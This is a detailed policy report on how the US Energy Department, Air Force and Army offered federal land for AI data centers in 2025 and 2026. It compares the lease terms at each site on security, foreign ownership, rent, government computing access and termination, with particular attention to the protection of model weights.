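The Energy Department opened its first competition for data center land on September 8, 2025, 47 days after President Trump revoked the January order. It invited companies to apply for leases at Idaho National Laboratory, its nuclear research site in eastern Idaho, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Requests for Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed on September 30. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) announced the last request, for Paducah, on November 4, but Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* dates it to October 31. These were the first solicitations the department wrote without a presidential instruction to protect model weights or have models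 tested.

The Oak Ridge request is the best guide to what the department wanted because it sets out the proposed lease terms at length. For Idaho, Savannah River and Paducah, this report relies on summaries by law firms and by Sweetspot, a service that tracks government contracts. These summaries may leave out terms that are in the documents, so a missing term is weaker evidence that the department didn't propose it at those sites than at Oak Ridge.

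### What the department offered and asked for

Under all four solicitations, the government supplies land "as is" and little else. At the Idaho site, the department would not provide electricity, water rights or fiber connections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Because the department contributes so little, it has less bargaining power when it asks for costly security.

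The Idaho terms in the table below come mainly from McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, the Paducah terms from Perkins Coie, and the Savannah River terms from Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals* page on that site. Sweetspot's separate *Request for Proposals* page on Oak Ridge adds the lease length, which the department gave in answers to bidders' questions.

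| | Idaho | Oak Ridge | Savannah River | Paducah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | About 44,000 acres for rapid projects | About 245 acres | 250 to 450 acres, from 3,103 on offer | About 785 acres |
| Lease length | At least 10 years of operation, after up to 3.5 years of development and construction; renewable | 20 to 30 years, renewable | Up to 50 years | No figure reported |
| Rent | Mainly cash | Bidder proposes it | Bidder proposes it and pays for the appraisal | Not reported |
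| Security plan | Not reported | Required | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access to the site | Not reported | Officials may enter; no special rules for visitors | Badges required | Not reported |
| Foreign ownership | Not reported | US majority ownership and control; reviews throughout the lease | US majority ownership; review of foreign influence | Not reported |
| Government claim on computing power | None; bidders may offer some | None; bidders may offer some | None reported | None reported |
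| Removal of the project | Lessee, over a period to be negotiated | Lessee, backed by a bond | Lessee, backed by a bond | Lessee |

The gaps in the Paducah column matter most because the department has already chosen a developer there. Perkins Coie's comparison mentions neither an ownership rule nor a security plan for Paducah, but the four documents share a good deal of wording, so bidders there may well have faced requirements like those at Oak Ridge.

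### The security plan

At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy requires a security plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and "other" risks. The department and the winning bidder then refine the plan, using existing standards and adapting it to the site and planned activities. Officials will keep reviewing security for the life of the lease and can demand further measures. If they find a serious risk that the lessee cannot reduce enough, they can end the lease.

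These powers are broad enough to cover model theft. While refining the plan, an official could require the lessee to meet one of RAND's security levels and to bind its tenants to do the same. But the lease requirements and the section on security plans never mention model weights, so an official who considers only fences and network passwords would also satisfy the solicitation. The January order at least named weights as something to protect. The reliance on "existing standards" makes the omission worse, since those standards leave checkpoints poorly protected.

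A strong security plan also does little to help a bidder win. The department ranks five selection factors and gives the most weight to the return to the government and the bidder's finances. Security is one of 17 elements in the project plan, which ties with the project description as the least important factor. A bidder with extra money would therefore do better to spend it on higher rent than on a more secure server hall. The department can still reject a bidder whose security risks it considers unmanageable, so security plans must meet a minimum standard, which the department has not published.

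The public may never see a finished security plan. Bidders can mark sensitive parts of their proposals as confidential, and the department decides what to release under the Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy makes sense for details such as guard schedules and network diagrams, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a plan protects model weights.

Oak Ridge offers less physical protection than one might expect of a national laboratory. The 95 acres beside the laboratory lie outside its fence, and a state highway separates the two parcels. The other 150 acres include the footprint of K-25, a wartime uranium enrichment plant that is now part of a national historical park. A data center on the footprint would be hard to keep inconspicuous, because its design would have to convey the old plant's enormous size and it would stand next to a viewing platform and a museum that receive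 visitors daily.

The lessee must build any fence the department considers necessary, and the fence must not keep officials out in an emergency. That right of entry covers the land and buildings but does not entitle officials to log in to the servers or examine a tenant's model.

Savannah River controls entry more tightly. Workers at the lessee's facilities will need badges to enter the site but not security clearances, according to Sweetspot. Badging gives the government a record of who enters and leaves, which could help investigators after a theft. However, the controls presumably exist to protect the site's nuclear work, and a disgruntled engineer with a valid badge could still copy a model.

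### Foreign investors and suppliers

The Oak Ridge terms are much more specific about foreign influence than about cybersecurity. Bidders must be organized under US law, be majority owned and controlled domestically, and have a place of business in the United States. They must also certify that no project participant is an "entity of concern". The term covers companies on several government lists, including the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies and the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. The Energy Secretary can add any entity that he thinks poses an unmanageable threat of harm to national security or of intellectual property theft.

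Reviews continue after the lease begins. The lessee has 15 business days to report changes that make its disclosures inaccurate, and the department can require a person or company to leave the project. If the department cannot reduce a serious risk, it can terminate the lease. The lessee cannot appeal the result of the review.

An appendix of possible lease clauses lists the events that would require advance notice. They include a change of directors, a new parent company with ties to a foreign country of concern, debts to an entity there, and venture capital from a fund whose leaders have such ties. A lessee would also have to report certain changes to its equipment, for example if it planned to connect devices from such a country to the internet or give a company from there remote access.

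One item on the list requires the lessee to give notice before it or a project partner licenses or transfers technology to a foreign country of concern, if the technology is in the same area as the project. This would seem to cover an AI company that licensed its model weights to a Chinese firm, but only if the company counts as a project partner. A customer that rents servers from a cloud company on the site probably doesn't. The clause requires notice of such a deal but does not prohibit it.

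The Oak Ridge terms show companies more clearly than the January order did which investors will cause problems. It is less certain how far down the contract chain the terms apply. According to Sweetspot's summary of the department's answers to bidders, foreign ownership restrictions apply to tenants, which would cover a cloud company that rents a data hall but may not cover that company's customers.

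### Rent and computing power

The department set no price for the land at Oak Ridge. Bidders propose what they will pay during development, construction and operation, and support the figure with evidence from the local property market. They may offer payment in kind, such as space in the data center or shared infrastructure, if the law allows the department to accept it.

One stated aim of the Oak Ridge lease is to identify ways to support the national laboratory's needs for high-performance computing and AI from as early as October 2028. When choosing among proposals, the department may also consider how much access to computing each would give the site. Bidders may discuss supplying computing power to the department or to researchers who work with it, and McDonald and colleagues report a similar invitation at Idaho. Supplying computing is optional. The Oak Ridge project has to be viable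 without any purchase or contribution from the department, and a computing agreement that is not part of the rent would need a separate contract.

The department's loan program gives lessees a reason to avoid offering computing power as rent. Its Loan Programs Office can lend up to 80 percent of an energy project's eligible cost for up to 30 years. By law, however, the office generally can't guarantee a loan if it expects a federal agency to support the project or obtain goods or services from it. Projects on leased federal land are exempt only if the lessee pays all the rent in cash, at fair market value, into the Treasury, so a lessee that paid some of its rent in computing power would lose the exemption.

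A lessee that borrowed $1.6 billion through the program for a $2 billion power plant, at an interest rate one percentage point below the market, would save $16 million in the first year. Offering the laboratory a few million dollars' worth of computing each year would not be worthwhile if it put that loan at risk. Ordinary purchases at market prices do not normally trigger the restriction, nor does the mere possibility of federal support when the office commits to the loan. A lessee could therefore sell computing to the laboratory later on commercial terms, but the government would have no priority over other customers if the servers were full.

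### How a lease can end

The draft lease for the land beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory lets the department terminate it for a national emergency or a change in the laboratory's mission, according to Sweetspot's summary. Lenders will dislike both grounds because a borrower cannot prevent either. The risk to them depends largely on how the final lease defines an emergency.

Termination is also a poor way to get computing power in a crisis. The department would get its land back, but the lessee and its tenants would keep their servers and probably spend the emergency moving them. The threat of eviction might persuade a company to sell some capacity. The solicitation doesn't include a priority-use clause, which would provide that capacity without the disruption of an eviction.

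An Oak Ridge lessee needs the department's approval before assigning its interest in the project as collateral. This lets officials examine the lender, which might later try to install a replacement operator. In some cases, the department can refuse to approve a collateral assignment or a sublease for "any justifiable reason," so its consent is probably its most useful power over the lessee's partners.

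At the site near the laboratory, the lessee must decommission the project no later than 24 months before the lease expires. The department expects development and construction to take 18 months to three and a half years, so under a 20-year lease the data center would operate for roughly 14.5 to 16.5 years before a renewal.

The lease has detailed terms for restoring the land, including wetlands. The lessee surveys the vegetation, wildlife, soil and water before building, and the department later sets restoration targets by comparing the site with a similar plot elsewhere on its land. Monitoring typically lasts more than five years. These terms don't require the lessee to erase or destroy the drives that held customers' data and model weights. Most cloud companies do this anyway, but the department could easily have required it in the lease.

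### What became of the January order's terms

The security plan takes the place of the January order's technical standards but is vaguer, while the rules on foreign influence replace its investor terms with more detailed ones. Oak Ridge's requirements have no equivalent of the order's other security and access terms, so lessees do not have to sign a testing agreement, help assess models for national security purposes, offer the government access to models at market rates, or plan to share computing power with startups.

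The department is unusual among landlords because Biden's 2024 memorandum had put it in charge of testing AI models for nuclear risks. A lease on its land was a natural place to ask for access to models, and nothing in the leasing laws or Order 14318 prevented it. Officials may have expected voluntary agreements with the big AI companies to cover the models that mattered. They may also have seen little point in asking a property developer for a model it did not own.

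Reports on the other three solicitations do not mention model weights or model testing either. Law firms write these reports for prospective bidders and would probably have mentioned an unusual duty to let the government test models, so the solicitations are unlikely to contain one.

Dropping these terms made the land easier to lease. According to Sweetspot's pages, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sent people to an information day for Savannah River bidders, and AMD, Intel and Oracle attended the one for Oak Ridge. No one can know how many would have come if the January order had still applied. Attending did not commit the companies to anything, and those the department has since chosen to develop its sites are not AI companies.

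### Portsmouth: a lease outside the four competitions

The department's largest project is at a fifth site, the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio. Energy Secretary Chris Wright broke ground there on March 20, 2026, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. The plan is for 10 gigawatts of data centers, supplied by 9.2 gigawatts of new gas power. Four months later, crews were still demolishing the old plant and laying foundations.

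Latitude Media describes the site as leased by SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. This is the strongest indication that any of the department's AI data center leases is in force, but it comes from one clause in an article about electricity supply. The article does not give the lease's length, rent or security terms.

If SoftBank owns most of SB Energy, as the word "subsidiary" suggests, the company would not have qualified to bid at Oak Ridge, which requires majority domestic ownership and control. There is a reasonable case for treating a Japanese investor differently from a Chinese one, since Japan is a close US ally. Even so, SB Energy seems to be leasing the department's biggest site, so the Oak Ridge rule was evidently a term of that competition and not a condition on all department land.

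### Savannah River: negotiations with Amentum

On July 20, 2026, NNSA announced that it had chosen Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a one-gigawatt data center with its own power source (NNSA 2026). If "phased" means that the agency would release the land in stages, then after signing it could withhold the next tract until Amentum fixed a security problem. It could also update its requirements between stages as attackers improved. Amentum will want firm rights to the later tracts, since investors may not pay for a large power plant if only a small first phase is guaranteed.

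No AI company appears as the lead party here. Amentum's long experience at government sites should help with guards, badges and safety rules. The companies that install and run the servers will have the harder job of protecting models.

### Paducah: a campus without announced users

The Department of Energy announced on July 29, 2026 that it had selected Brookfield and NextEra for the data center campus at Paducah. The campus would need 1.8 gigawatts of electricity. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, and the partners would send any surplus to the regional grid. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, gives the computing capacity as 1.2 gigawatts. The other 0.6 gigawatts presumably goes to cooling and other overheads, or stays in reserve. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino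 reports 2032.

The department's solicitation for Paducah expressed a preference for innovative energy, including nuclear and geothermal, but the winning project runs on gas. Preferences in a solicitation are a poor guide to the final deal, and any security terms at Paducah that bidders could negotiate may also have changed.

Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026) reported days later that Brookfield was still discussing the space with possible users. Without a known user, any lease term about models has to be a promise by Brookfield about its future tenants, which it would keep through flow-down clauses in their contracts. Such terms are easier to set before tenants sign, because a company can read the conditions, estimate their cost and decide whether to rent. To add them later, Brookfield would have to reopen the contract, and the tenant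 could refuse or ask for money.

The department's bargaining position will weaken as construction proceeds. It can easily refuse an unsuitable tenant while the campus is still being designed, but by 2031 a refusal could leave billions of dollars' worth of buildings empty. Brookfield's lenders, local officials and the power company would all press the department to relent. If the department wants a say over who trains models at Paducah, it needs to put that in the lease before Brookfield borrows the money.

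Tenants could range from a frontier AI company to a bank, so one strict standard for all of them would be wasteful. A lease could set a basic level of security for every tenant and a higher one for any tenant that trains or stores a model above a stated capability. The lessee would have to notify the department before such a tenant moved in. This approach would keep costs down for ordinary tenants, but it relies on tenants describing their models honestly.

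Some protections, such as shielded rooms, have to be built before a tenant arrives. A developer with no customers will probably build what most customers want and avoid paying for features that few may need. An AI company that wanted the highest levels of security would then find the campus unsuitable or accept less protection than it had planned.

What Brookfield can promise the government also depends on who owns the servers. Its estimate that 70 percent of the $100 billion will go into equipment does not show who will buy it. If Brookfield buys the chips and rents out finished computing power, it can control the hardware and make many commitments about it. If tenants bring their own servers, Brookfield controls little beyond the building, electricity and network connections, and must rely on its tenants for the rest.

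Cleanup of the old plant will continue until about 2065, at a projected cost of about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press. If the campus opens in 2031, it will share the reservation with cleanup workers for more than three decades. The lessee and the government will need to agree on who controls the roads and gates and whose guards respond to an intruder.

### Idaho, Oak Ridge and the state of the leases

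The department had hoped to move faster at the other two sites, Idaho and Oak Ridge. It expected to announce its choice at Idaho on December 19, 2025, six weeks after applications were due. Department of Energy slides show a planned announcement for Oak Ridge in the first or second quarter of 2026. An Associated Press article about Paducah at the start of August 2026 also named Portsmouth and Savannah River in describing the department's data center projects, but did not mention a developer at Idaho or Oak Ridge. The article may not have listed every project, so this is only weak evidence that the department had still not chosen anyone.

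A delay is plausible. The department reserved the right to cancel the Oak Ridge competition and reject every proposal. Before it can let construction start, it must complete an environmental review and, for the K-25 footprint, get the parties to a historic preservation agreement to approve the development. Officials may sign a conditional lease in the meantime, which could settle the security terms long before anyone knows whether the project will go ahead.

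In early August 2026, the department's leases stood as follows.

| Site | Chosen company | Lease status | Public terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | Leased, according to Latitude Media | Planned size and power supply |
| Savannah River | Amentum | In negotiation | Planned size; general terms of the solicitation |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | Not confirmed; the companies said they had signed a partnership | Planned size, investment, jobs and power supply |
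| Oak Ridge | None reported | None reported | Solicitation and draft lease |
| Idaho | None reported | None reported | General terms of the solicitation |

The legal status of the Paducah site is unclear because "partnership" has no fixed legal meaning in this setting. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky credited the Energy Secretary with "securing a long-term commitment from the federal government", which suggests that some agreement exists. It could be a lease or a preliminary agreement that leaves the lease for later. The power contract still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator.

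Portsmouth was the only site with a reported lease, and the terms of that lease had not been published. The fullest public terms were for Oak Ridge, which had no reported lessee. Determining whether the government has asked a company on Energy Department land to protect model weights would require the Portsmouth lease, and later the leases for Savannah River and Paducah. A Freedom of Information Act request might produce them, though the department could withhold business and security details, which may include any clauses on protecting weights.

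## Air Force bases, from October 2025

The Air Force made the first military offer of land for AI data centers on October 15, 2025, five weeks after the Energy Department opened its competition for Idaho. It invited proposals for five active bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Its published terms deal mostly with keeping the data centers from harming the bases and contain very little on protecting the AI models the data centers would hold.

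### Size, rent and length of lease

Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft, accounts for 2,115 of the 3,101 acres on offer. The other four bases each offer between 193 and 300 acres, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025).

The Air Force accepted only projects that qualify under Order 14318. In its notice, it asked for more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load and at least $500 million in capital spending. The spending requirement is easier to meet, since a 100-megawatt data center would cost about $5.6 billion, or 11 times the minimum, at Paducah's planned cost of $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts. Bidders could start below 100 megawatts if later phases took the project past that size within a reasonable time.

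The full request also required bidders to have finished at least three AI data center projects of more than 100 megawatts in the previous three years, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers*. Few companies could have met that requirement in late 2025. An AI company that rents its computing power would probably have failed, even if it protects its models well. A developer could have qualified with three poorly secured data centers.

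The proposed lease at Edwards would run for 50 years. Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases* reports that the Air Force told industry it could offer a longer lease if that promoted national defense or the public interest, which is the leasing statute's test for any term over five years. If operators replace AI chips every five years, a 50-year lease covers ten generations of hardware, so a security clause that refers to particular equipment would be out of date for most of the lease.

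Lessees owe at least fair market value, plus a one-time payment of about $250,000 for the Air Force's administrative costs. The notice asked for money, but *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, which the Air Force published afterwards, allows cash, in-kind payment or both. The Edwards version mentions support for base gyms and chapels. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the first aim in the request was to optimize the cash that lessees pay. A bidder that spends more on guards or isolated storage has less left to offer as rent, and the other aims the newspaper lists, which concern Air Force missions, utilities and relations with neighbors, do not include protecting models.

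### Commercial computing and emergency power

The Air Force doesn't plan to use the computers. Its answers describe the data centers as primarily for commercial customers and don't require or guarantee any Air Force use. A unit that wanted computing power would have to negotiate its own agreement outside the lease. The published terms also give the government no right to test models.

Because the government is not buying anything from the lessee, it is not subject to the security rules that Doran and colleagues list for procurement contracts. Even if an Air Force unit became a customer, the rules in its contract would cover the unit's own data and probably not the model weights of an AI company renting a neighboring hall.

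In its notice, the Air Force required the right of first refusal on power from any plant that a lessee builds on site. The answers narrow this right to grid outages, with the supply to be negotiated separately. If the plant could not supply both the base and the servers during an outage, the data center would have to cut its load. Training runs can pause, but the building's locks, cameras and network monitoring would have to stay on, so a careful lease would reserve enough power for them.

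### Inside or outside the fence

Construction workers and data center staff may have to undergo background checks and pass through base security every day, depending on the parcel. The Air Force will try to move the base fence so that the data center has its own entrance, separate from the base's security. Where it can't, everyone working on the data center must meet the base's security requirements.

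Two private projects near Tucson show how many workers a base could have to admit. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the developer of one expects about 3,000 temporary construction jobs and 180 permanent ones, and that the other would bring about 4,200 construction jobs and up to 400 permanent ones. Screening thousands of temporary workers at a base gate would be slow, and many would then work close to military aircraft. A separate entrance avoids both problems. Edwards is well suited to one because its parcels lie around the inside of the perimeter, far from populated areas. A parcel in the middle of a base would need a fenced corridor, or its workers would have to use the main gates.

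If the base's fence is moved so that the data center sits outside it, an intruder no longer has to get past the base's gates and patrols to reach the building. The data center is then about as exposed as one on private land, and the lessee has to replace the lost protection with its own fence and guards. Edwards advertised its parcels partly on the "security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property". The published answers don't settle whether patrols would continue outside the new fence, so a bidder that values them should ask.

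The lessee finances, builds, operates and maintains the data center, so it has to secure the building, and whoever owns the servers has to secure them. An Air Force spokesperson told Defense One that the service would take proper precautions "to protect the installation and its assets". Those assets do not include a commercial AI model. Unless the final lease adds a duty to protect model weights, that duty will come only from the contracts between the lessee, the cloud company and the AI company.

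Building in phases makes the site harder for the lessee to secure. The first server hall could be running customers' models while construction crews, who have the least screening, are still working on the second hall next to the most valuable equipment. A lessee could manage this with a second fence between the finished halls and the construction site.

### Protecting the base and protecting the weights

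"Security" in the Air Force's documents mostly means protecting the base from dangers the data center might bring. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One that letting many people onto a base creates openings for espionage and sabotage. She was also concerned about a private company's access to nearby exercises and test facilities. A crane operator could photograph a test aircraft, which would harm the Air Force without affecting the AI models on the site.

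Protecting model weights means guarding against anyone who might copy them, including people authorized to be in the building. An engineer who works for a tenant could pass the base's background check, enter the base and copy a checkpoint onto a drive. The base's security would have worked as intended, since the engineer never went near its aircraft or offices, but the engineer would still have stolen the AI company's model. Checks at the gate also don't stop hackers who attack remotely.

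The table sorts the Air Force's main terms by what they protect. The last three come from the Alaska offer of 2026.

| Term | Effect on the base's security | Effect on the security of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the fence | Keeps the data center's workers off the base | Removes a layer of protection unless the lessee replaces it |
| Base entry checks where the fence stays | Control who comes near aircraft and offices | Stop strangers, but not staff with passes or remote hackers |
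| First refusal on power in an outage | Keeps the base running | None, and could interrupt the data center's own systems |
| Contingency plan for utilities | Protects the base's power, water and communications | None |
| Ban on surveying by drone | Limits aerial views of the base | Very little |
| Standards for information technology and telecommunications | Could keep risky equipment off the base | Could be large, depending on the standards |
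| Government's right to terminate | Lets the Air Force remove a dangerous neighbor | Useful if the lease treats poor protection of weights as a breach |

The contingency plan shows how much the two aims can differ. It has to keep communication bandwidth reliable and affordable for the base and the surrounding community. A lessee could do that by laying more fiber, but without the limits on outgoing data that RAND describes, the extra capacity would help a thief copy a model faster.

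Some lease terms could protect both the base and the model weights if the Air Force wrote them to do so. Base entry checks would help protect weights if the lease also required stricter screening for the few people who can reach the servers. The right to inspect a building for hidden cameras could also cover how the operator stores checkpoints. The Air Force would need inspectors who understand AI clusters, and a base security force doesn't normally include them.

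### Foreign owners and the end of the lease

The Air Force's October notice sets no limit on foreign ownership, unlike the Energy Department's terms at Oak Ridge. The longer request attached to it may have set one, though Breaking Defense and Defense One report none. The Department of the Air Force has guidance on foreign investment near its bases, including questions to ask about a purchase before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews it. Investors in a data center inside a base warrant at least as much scrutiny as the buyer of a neighboring farm, so the final leases will probably include some rule on ownership.

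The October notice doesn't mention termination either, so the Air Force keeps its statutory power to revoke a lease at will unless the secretary waives it. Pettyjohn fears that the government will never regain control of the land. Her concern is reasonable in practice, even though the government legally keeps ownership and the lease has an end date. A 50-year lease signed in 2027 would run until 2077. By then the site may have billions of dollars' worth of buildings and a power plant that the base relies on in emergencies, and an Air Force secretary would find it very hard to close them.

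### The call for Alaska

The Air Force turned to Alaska before the first competition had finished. On February 17, 2026, it asked companies whether they were interested in leasing land there for large commercial data centers, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*. On April 10 it invited proposals for 12 parcels totaling 4,700 acres, about 50 percent more land than the five bases had offered. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* lists the locations as Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. Clear operates radars that watch for missile attacks, so a careless tenant could do more harm there than at most bases.

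The notice for this offer, the Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson*, omits the reference to Order 14318 and its 100-megawatt minimum. It is stricter about government use than the October notice. Bidders' plans could not include any government purchase of computing or power, so revenue from commercial customers had to cover a project's costs.

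According to Sweetspot's summaries of the Department of the Air Force's answers to bidders, lessees may get dedicated entrances and must follow national security provisions. The lease gives the government termination rights while also protecting lenders. The summaries don't give the grounds for termination or the content of the security provisions. Proposals also had to comply with security standards, which another summary, on the contract-tracking site that carries the notice, ties to information technology and telecommunications. These could range from the federal restrictions on Huawei equipment to a full set of network controls. The Air Force compares proposals on the project description, the financial return, the bidder's experience and the project plan, with no separate factor for security.

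Rent in Alaska must be paid in cash. Bidders could offer a fixed sum, a share of the project's earnings, or both. The Air Force preferred a share of revenue to a share of profit because it is less risky. The choice affects who pays for security. If the rent were 5 percent of profit and the lessee spent an extra $20 million a year on protecting models, the Air Force would bear $1 million of that cost through lower rent. If the rent were 5 percent of revenue, the extra spending would not change it. The Air Force would have no financial reason to oppose stricter security, but the lessee would pay for all of it.

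The Air Force set no minimum development timeline and no date by which a data center must open, although lessees owe rent while they build. A lessee could therefore install its first servers years after signing. Unless the lease requires each phase to meet the security standards in force when it opens, the standards that apply could be years old by then.

### What became of the proposals

The Air Force had expected to choose companies for the five bases in January 2026, but bidders had until May 29 to submit proposals for Arnold, and none did. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, a notice on the base's website, attributes this to responses from companies that took part in the selection process for several bases. It doesn't explain why they passed over Arnold. Possible reasons include the local power supply and developers' wariness of base rules, which the National Law Review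 described. The Air Force failed to lease the site even though its published terms included almost no requirements on model weights, so stricter conditions are unlikely to have attracted more bidders.

The Alaska deadline moved from May 29 to June 29. The Air Force does not appear to have announced a developer or a signed lease in Alaska or at any of the four remaining bases from the October offer.

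At Edwards, the base with the most land, the Air Force began new market research on August 17, 2026, with responses due by September 14. The Department of the Air Force's notice, *RFI Enhanced Use Leasing Project Edwards Air Force Base* (2026), concerns an enhanced-use lease but doesn't mention data centers, and it rules out choosing a lessee from the responses. The Air Force may be looking for other uses for the parcels it offered in October 2025, or it may have different land in mind.

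## Army bases, January to December 2026

At the start of 2026, the Army invited companies to build data centers on its bases. By the end of the year, it was inviting them to build power plants, with data centers optional. In between, it chose two firms to build at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and its officials began to describe these projects as a source of computing power for the military. They have not announced how much computing power the military would receive. If the companies supply it as rent, the amount could be very small, based on the likely price of the land.

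### The January request

In a notice dated January 21, three months after the Air Force's first offer, the Army asked for proposals for data centers at Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Dugway. Under the notice, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026), a lessee would hold the land for 50 years and could propose a renewal. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these would be the Army's first enhanced-use leases for data centers.

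The rent, payable in cash, in kind or both, had to at least match the Army's appraisal of fair market value, and the stated objective was to "maximize the financial return" from the land. Each bidder wrote its own security plan, covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The plan binds the winner only if the lease repeats or cites it. The Army could reward a good plan by choosing a bidder that offered less than the highest rent, but the notice does not mention security as a reason for doing so.

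The lessee must comply with all applicable laws and regulations "as they may be amended from time to time", a term that could matter more over 50 years. If Congress passes a law on protecting model weights, a lessee that breaks it would presumably also breach its lease, and the Army would not have to amend the lease to add the duty. The term doesn't cover voluntary standards, which include almost everything NIST and RAND have published on AI data centers. It also wouldn't make the lessee responsible for its tenants under a law that applied only to AI developers.

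According to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, bidders had to include in their proposals at least 100 megawatts of generation behind the meter, meaning on the data center's side of its grid connection. They also had to show how the power supply would grow to meet the finished data center's needs within five years of signing.

Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, reports that a parcel at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and that several at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing. At Fort Bliss, the Army had already cut the available land to 1,384 acres for cultural and environmental reasons, according to DefenseScoop.

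### The sample lease

A company that submitted a proposal accepted the sample business terms agreement and sample lease attached to the January request. The notice made the "substantive lease terms and clauses" non-negotiable and let the Army alone resolve any conflict between the documents. The Army could therefore have required every bidder to accept a clause on model weights by including it in the samples.

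The restriction applied only to bidders. The Army could change or waive any term of the request without notice. It could also open talks with a chosen company if the rent on offer needed "further refinement or enhancement". The rent, including any computing power, is therefore the part of the deal the Army most clearly left open until after it picked a winner.

The notice identifies the samples but does not include their clauses. The best guide to Army lease terms is Holland & Knight's account of the November round, which also has a non-negotiable sample lease. The lease length fell from 50 years to 25, so the two sample leases cannot be identical, and the November terms are only a rough indication of what Carlyle and CyrusOne accepted.

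Doran and colleagues use the January request as their example of federal leasing, in which the government may keep inspection rights and enforce security rules throughout construction and operation. The November terms also require lessees to test their backup power at least once a year and to have the size of their decommissioning bond reviewed every five years. Neither check covers how a tenant stores its checkpoints, so an official who wanted to inspect that storage would need a wider right of inspection, and probably the tenant's consent.

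The November round requires majority domestic ownership and excludes sanctioned parties, foreign adversaries and "foreign entities of concern". A fund from a country on none of those lists could still own 40 percent of a bidder, so the Army's review for undue foreign influence has to consider large minority stakes. The Army ruled out exceptions for money from allied countries when it answered investors' questions about its wider leasing program.

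According to the same set of answers, the Army conditionally awarded 1,065 acres at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas to HDUSA, a US subsidiary of the South Korean group Hanwha, for a factory making munitions ingredients. It made the award on January 20, the day before the date on the data center notice, even though HDUSA would presumably fail the November ownership test. As with SB Energy at Portsmouth, the ownership rule seems to depend on the competition and not on the land.

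The Army must also approve any assignment of a November lease or change in its ownership. Investment firms often sell an asset within about ten years, so a lease of 25 or 50 years could pass through several owners. Each sale gives the Army a chance to examine the buyer and, if it is willing to delay the deal, to ask for better security.

The November terms on termination favor the Army. The Army generally rejects financing that limits its right to terminate, and it will not let a borrower pledge Army land or ask the Army to guarantee a loan. It must also approve any cross-collateralization, in which a borrower pledges the same assets against the debts of several projects. Without that approval requirement, a lender could gain control of a data center on an Army base because the developer had defaulted on debt for a data center in another state.

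The detailed emergency clauses cover only electricity. In its answers to investors, the Army also calls for limited "step-in rights" in any agreement, "to ensure mission continuity". In project finance, such rights usually let one party temporarily take over a project when the other fails. The Army mentions them in an answer about intellectual property, so the term may also mean a right to keep using a partner's technology.

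If the lessee of a data center went bankrupt and the Army used step-in rights to bring in a replacement operator, people the AI companies had never vetted would be running a building that held their model weights. A lease with step-in rights therefore needs a rule on who may enter the server halls during a takeover. These rights would not give the Army a tenant's model, because the lessee cannot sign away property that belongs to someone else.

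### Carlyle and CyrusOne

On March 26, the Army announced that it would negotiate exclusively with the investment firm Carlyle over 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and with CyrusOne over about 1,201 acres at Dugway. CyrusOne runs data centers and could protect a building with its own staff, but Carlyle would need to bring in an operator. Neither company develops AI models, so any duty to protect model weights would need flow-down clauses to bind the companies that do.

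The Army did not name a winner for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that each company was expected to invest billions of dollars under a 50-year lease. The *Financial Times* put each project at about $2 billion, according to 李's Chinese-language article *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power").

At the planned Paducah campus, construction would cost about $1.7 billion for every 100 megawatts, and equipment more than twice as much. At similar costs, the $2 billion could plausibly pay for the buildings of a 100-megawatt site, but not for the chips. If the $2 billion figure is right, the tenants will probably buy the servers, and Carlyle would have to obtain any computing power it gives the Army from a tenant.

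Negotiations have taken longer than the Army hoped. Breaking Defense's *Companies to enter negotiations to build commercial data centers on Army installations* reports that David Fitzgerald, then performing the duties of deputy undersecretary, wanted to sign the first lease in the Army's overall leasing program by July 1. In October, ExecutiveGov's *Army’s Marc Andersen Outlines SCI Priorities* still described Carlyle and CyrusOne as preferred partners for negotiation. On November 28, J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) called both selections conditional. The Army does not appear to have announced a signed lease for either site.

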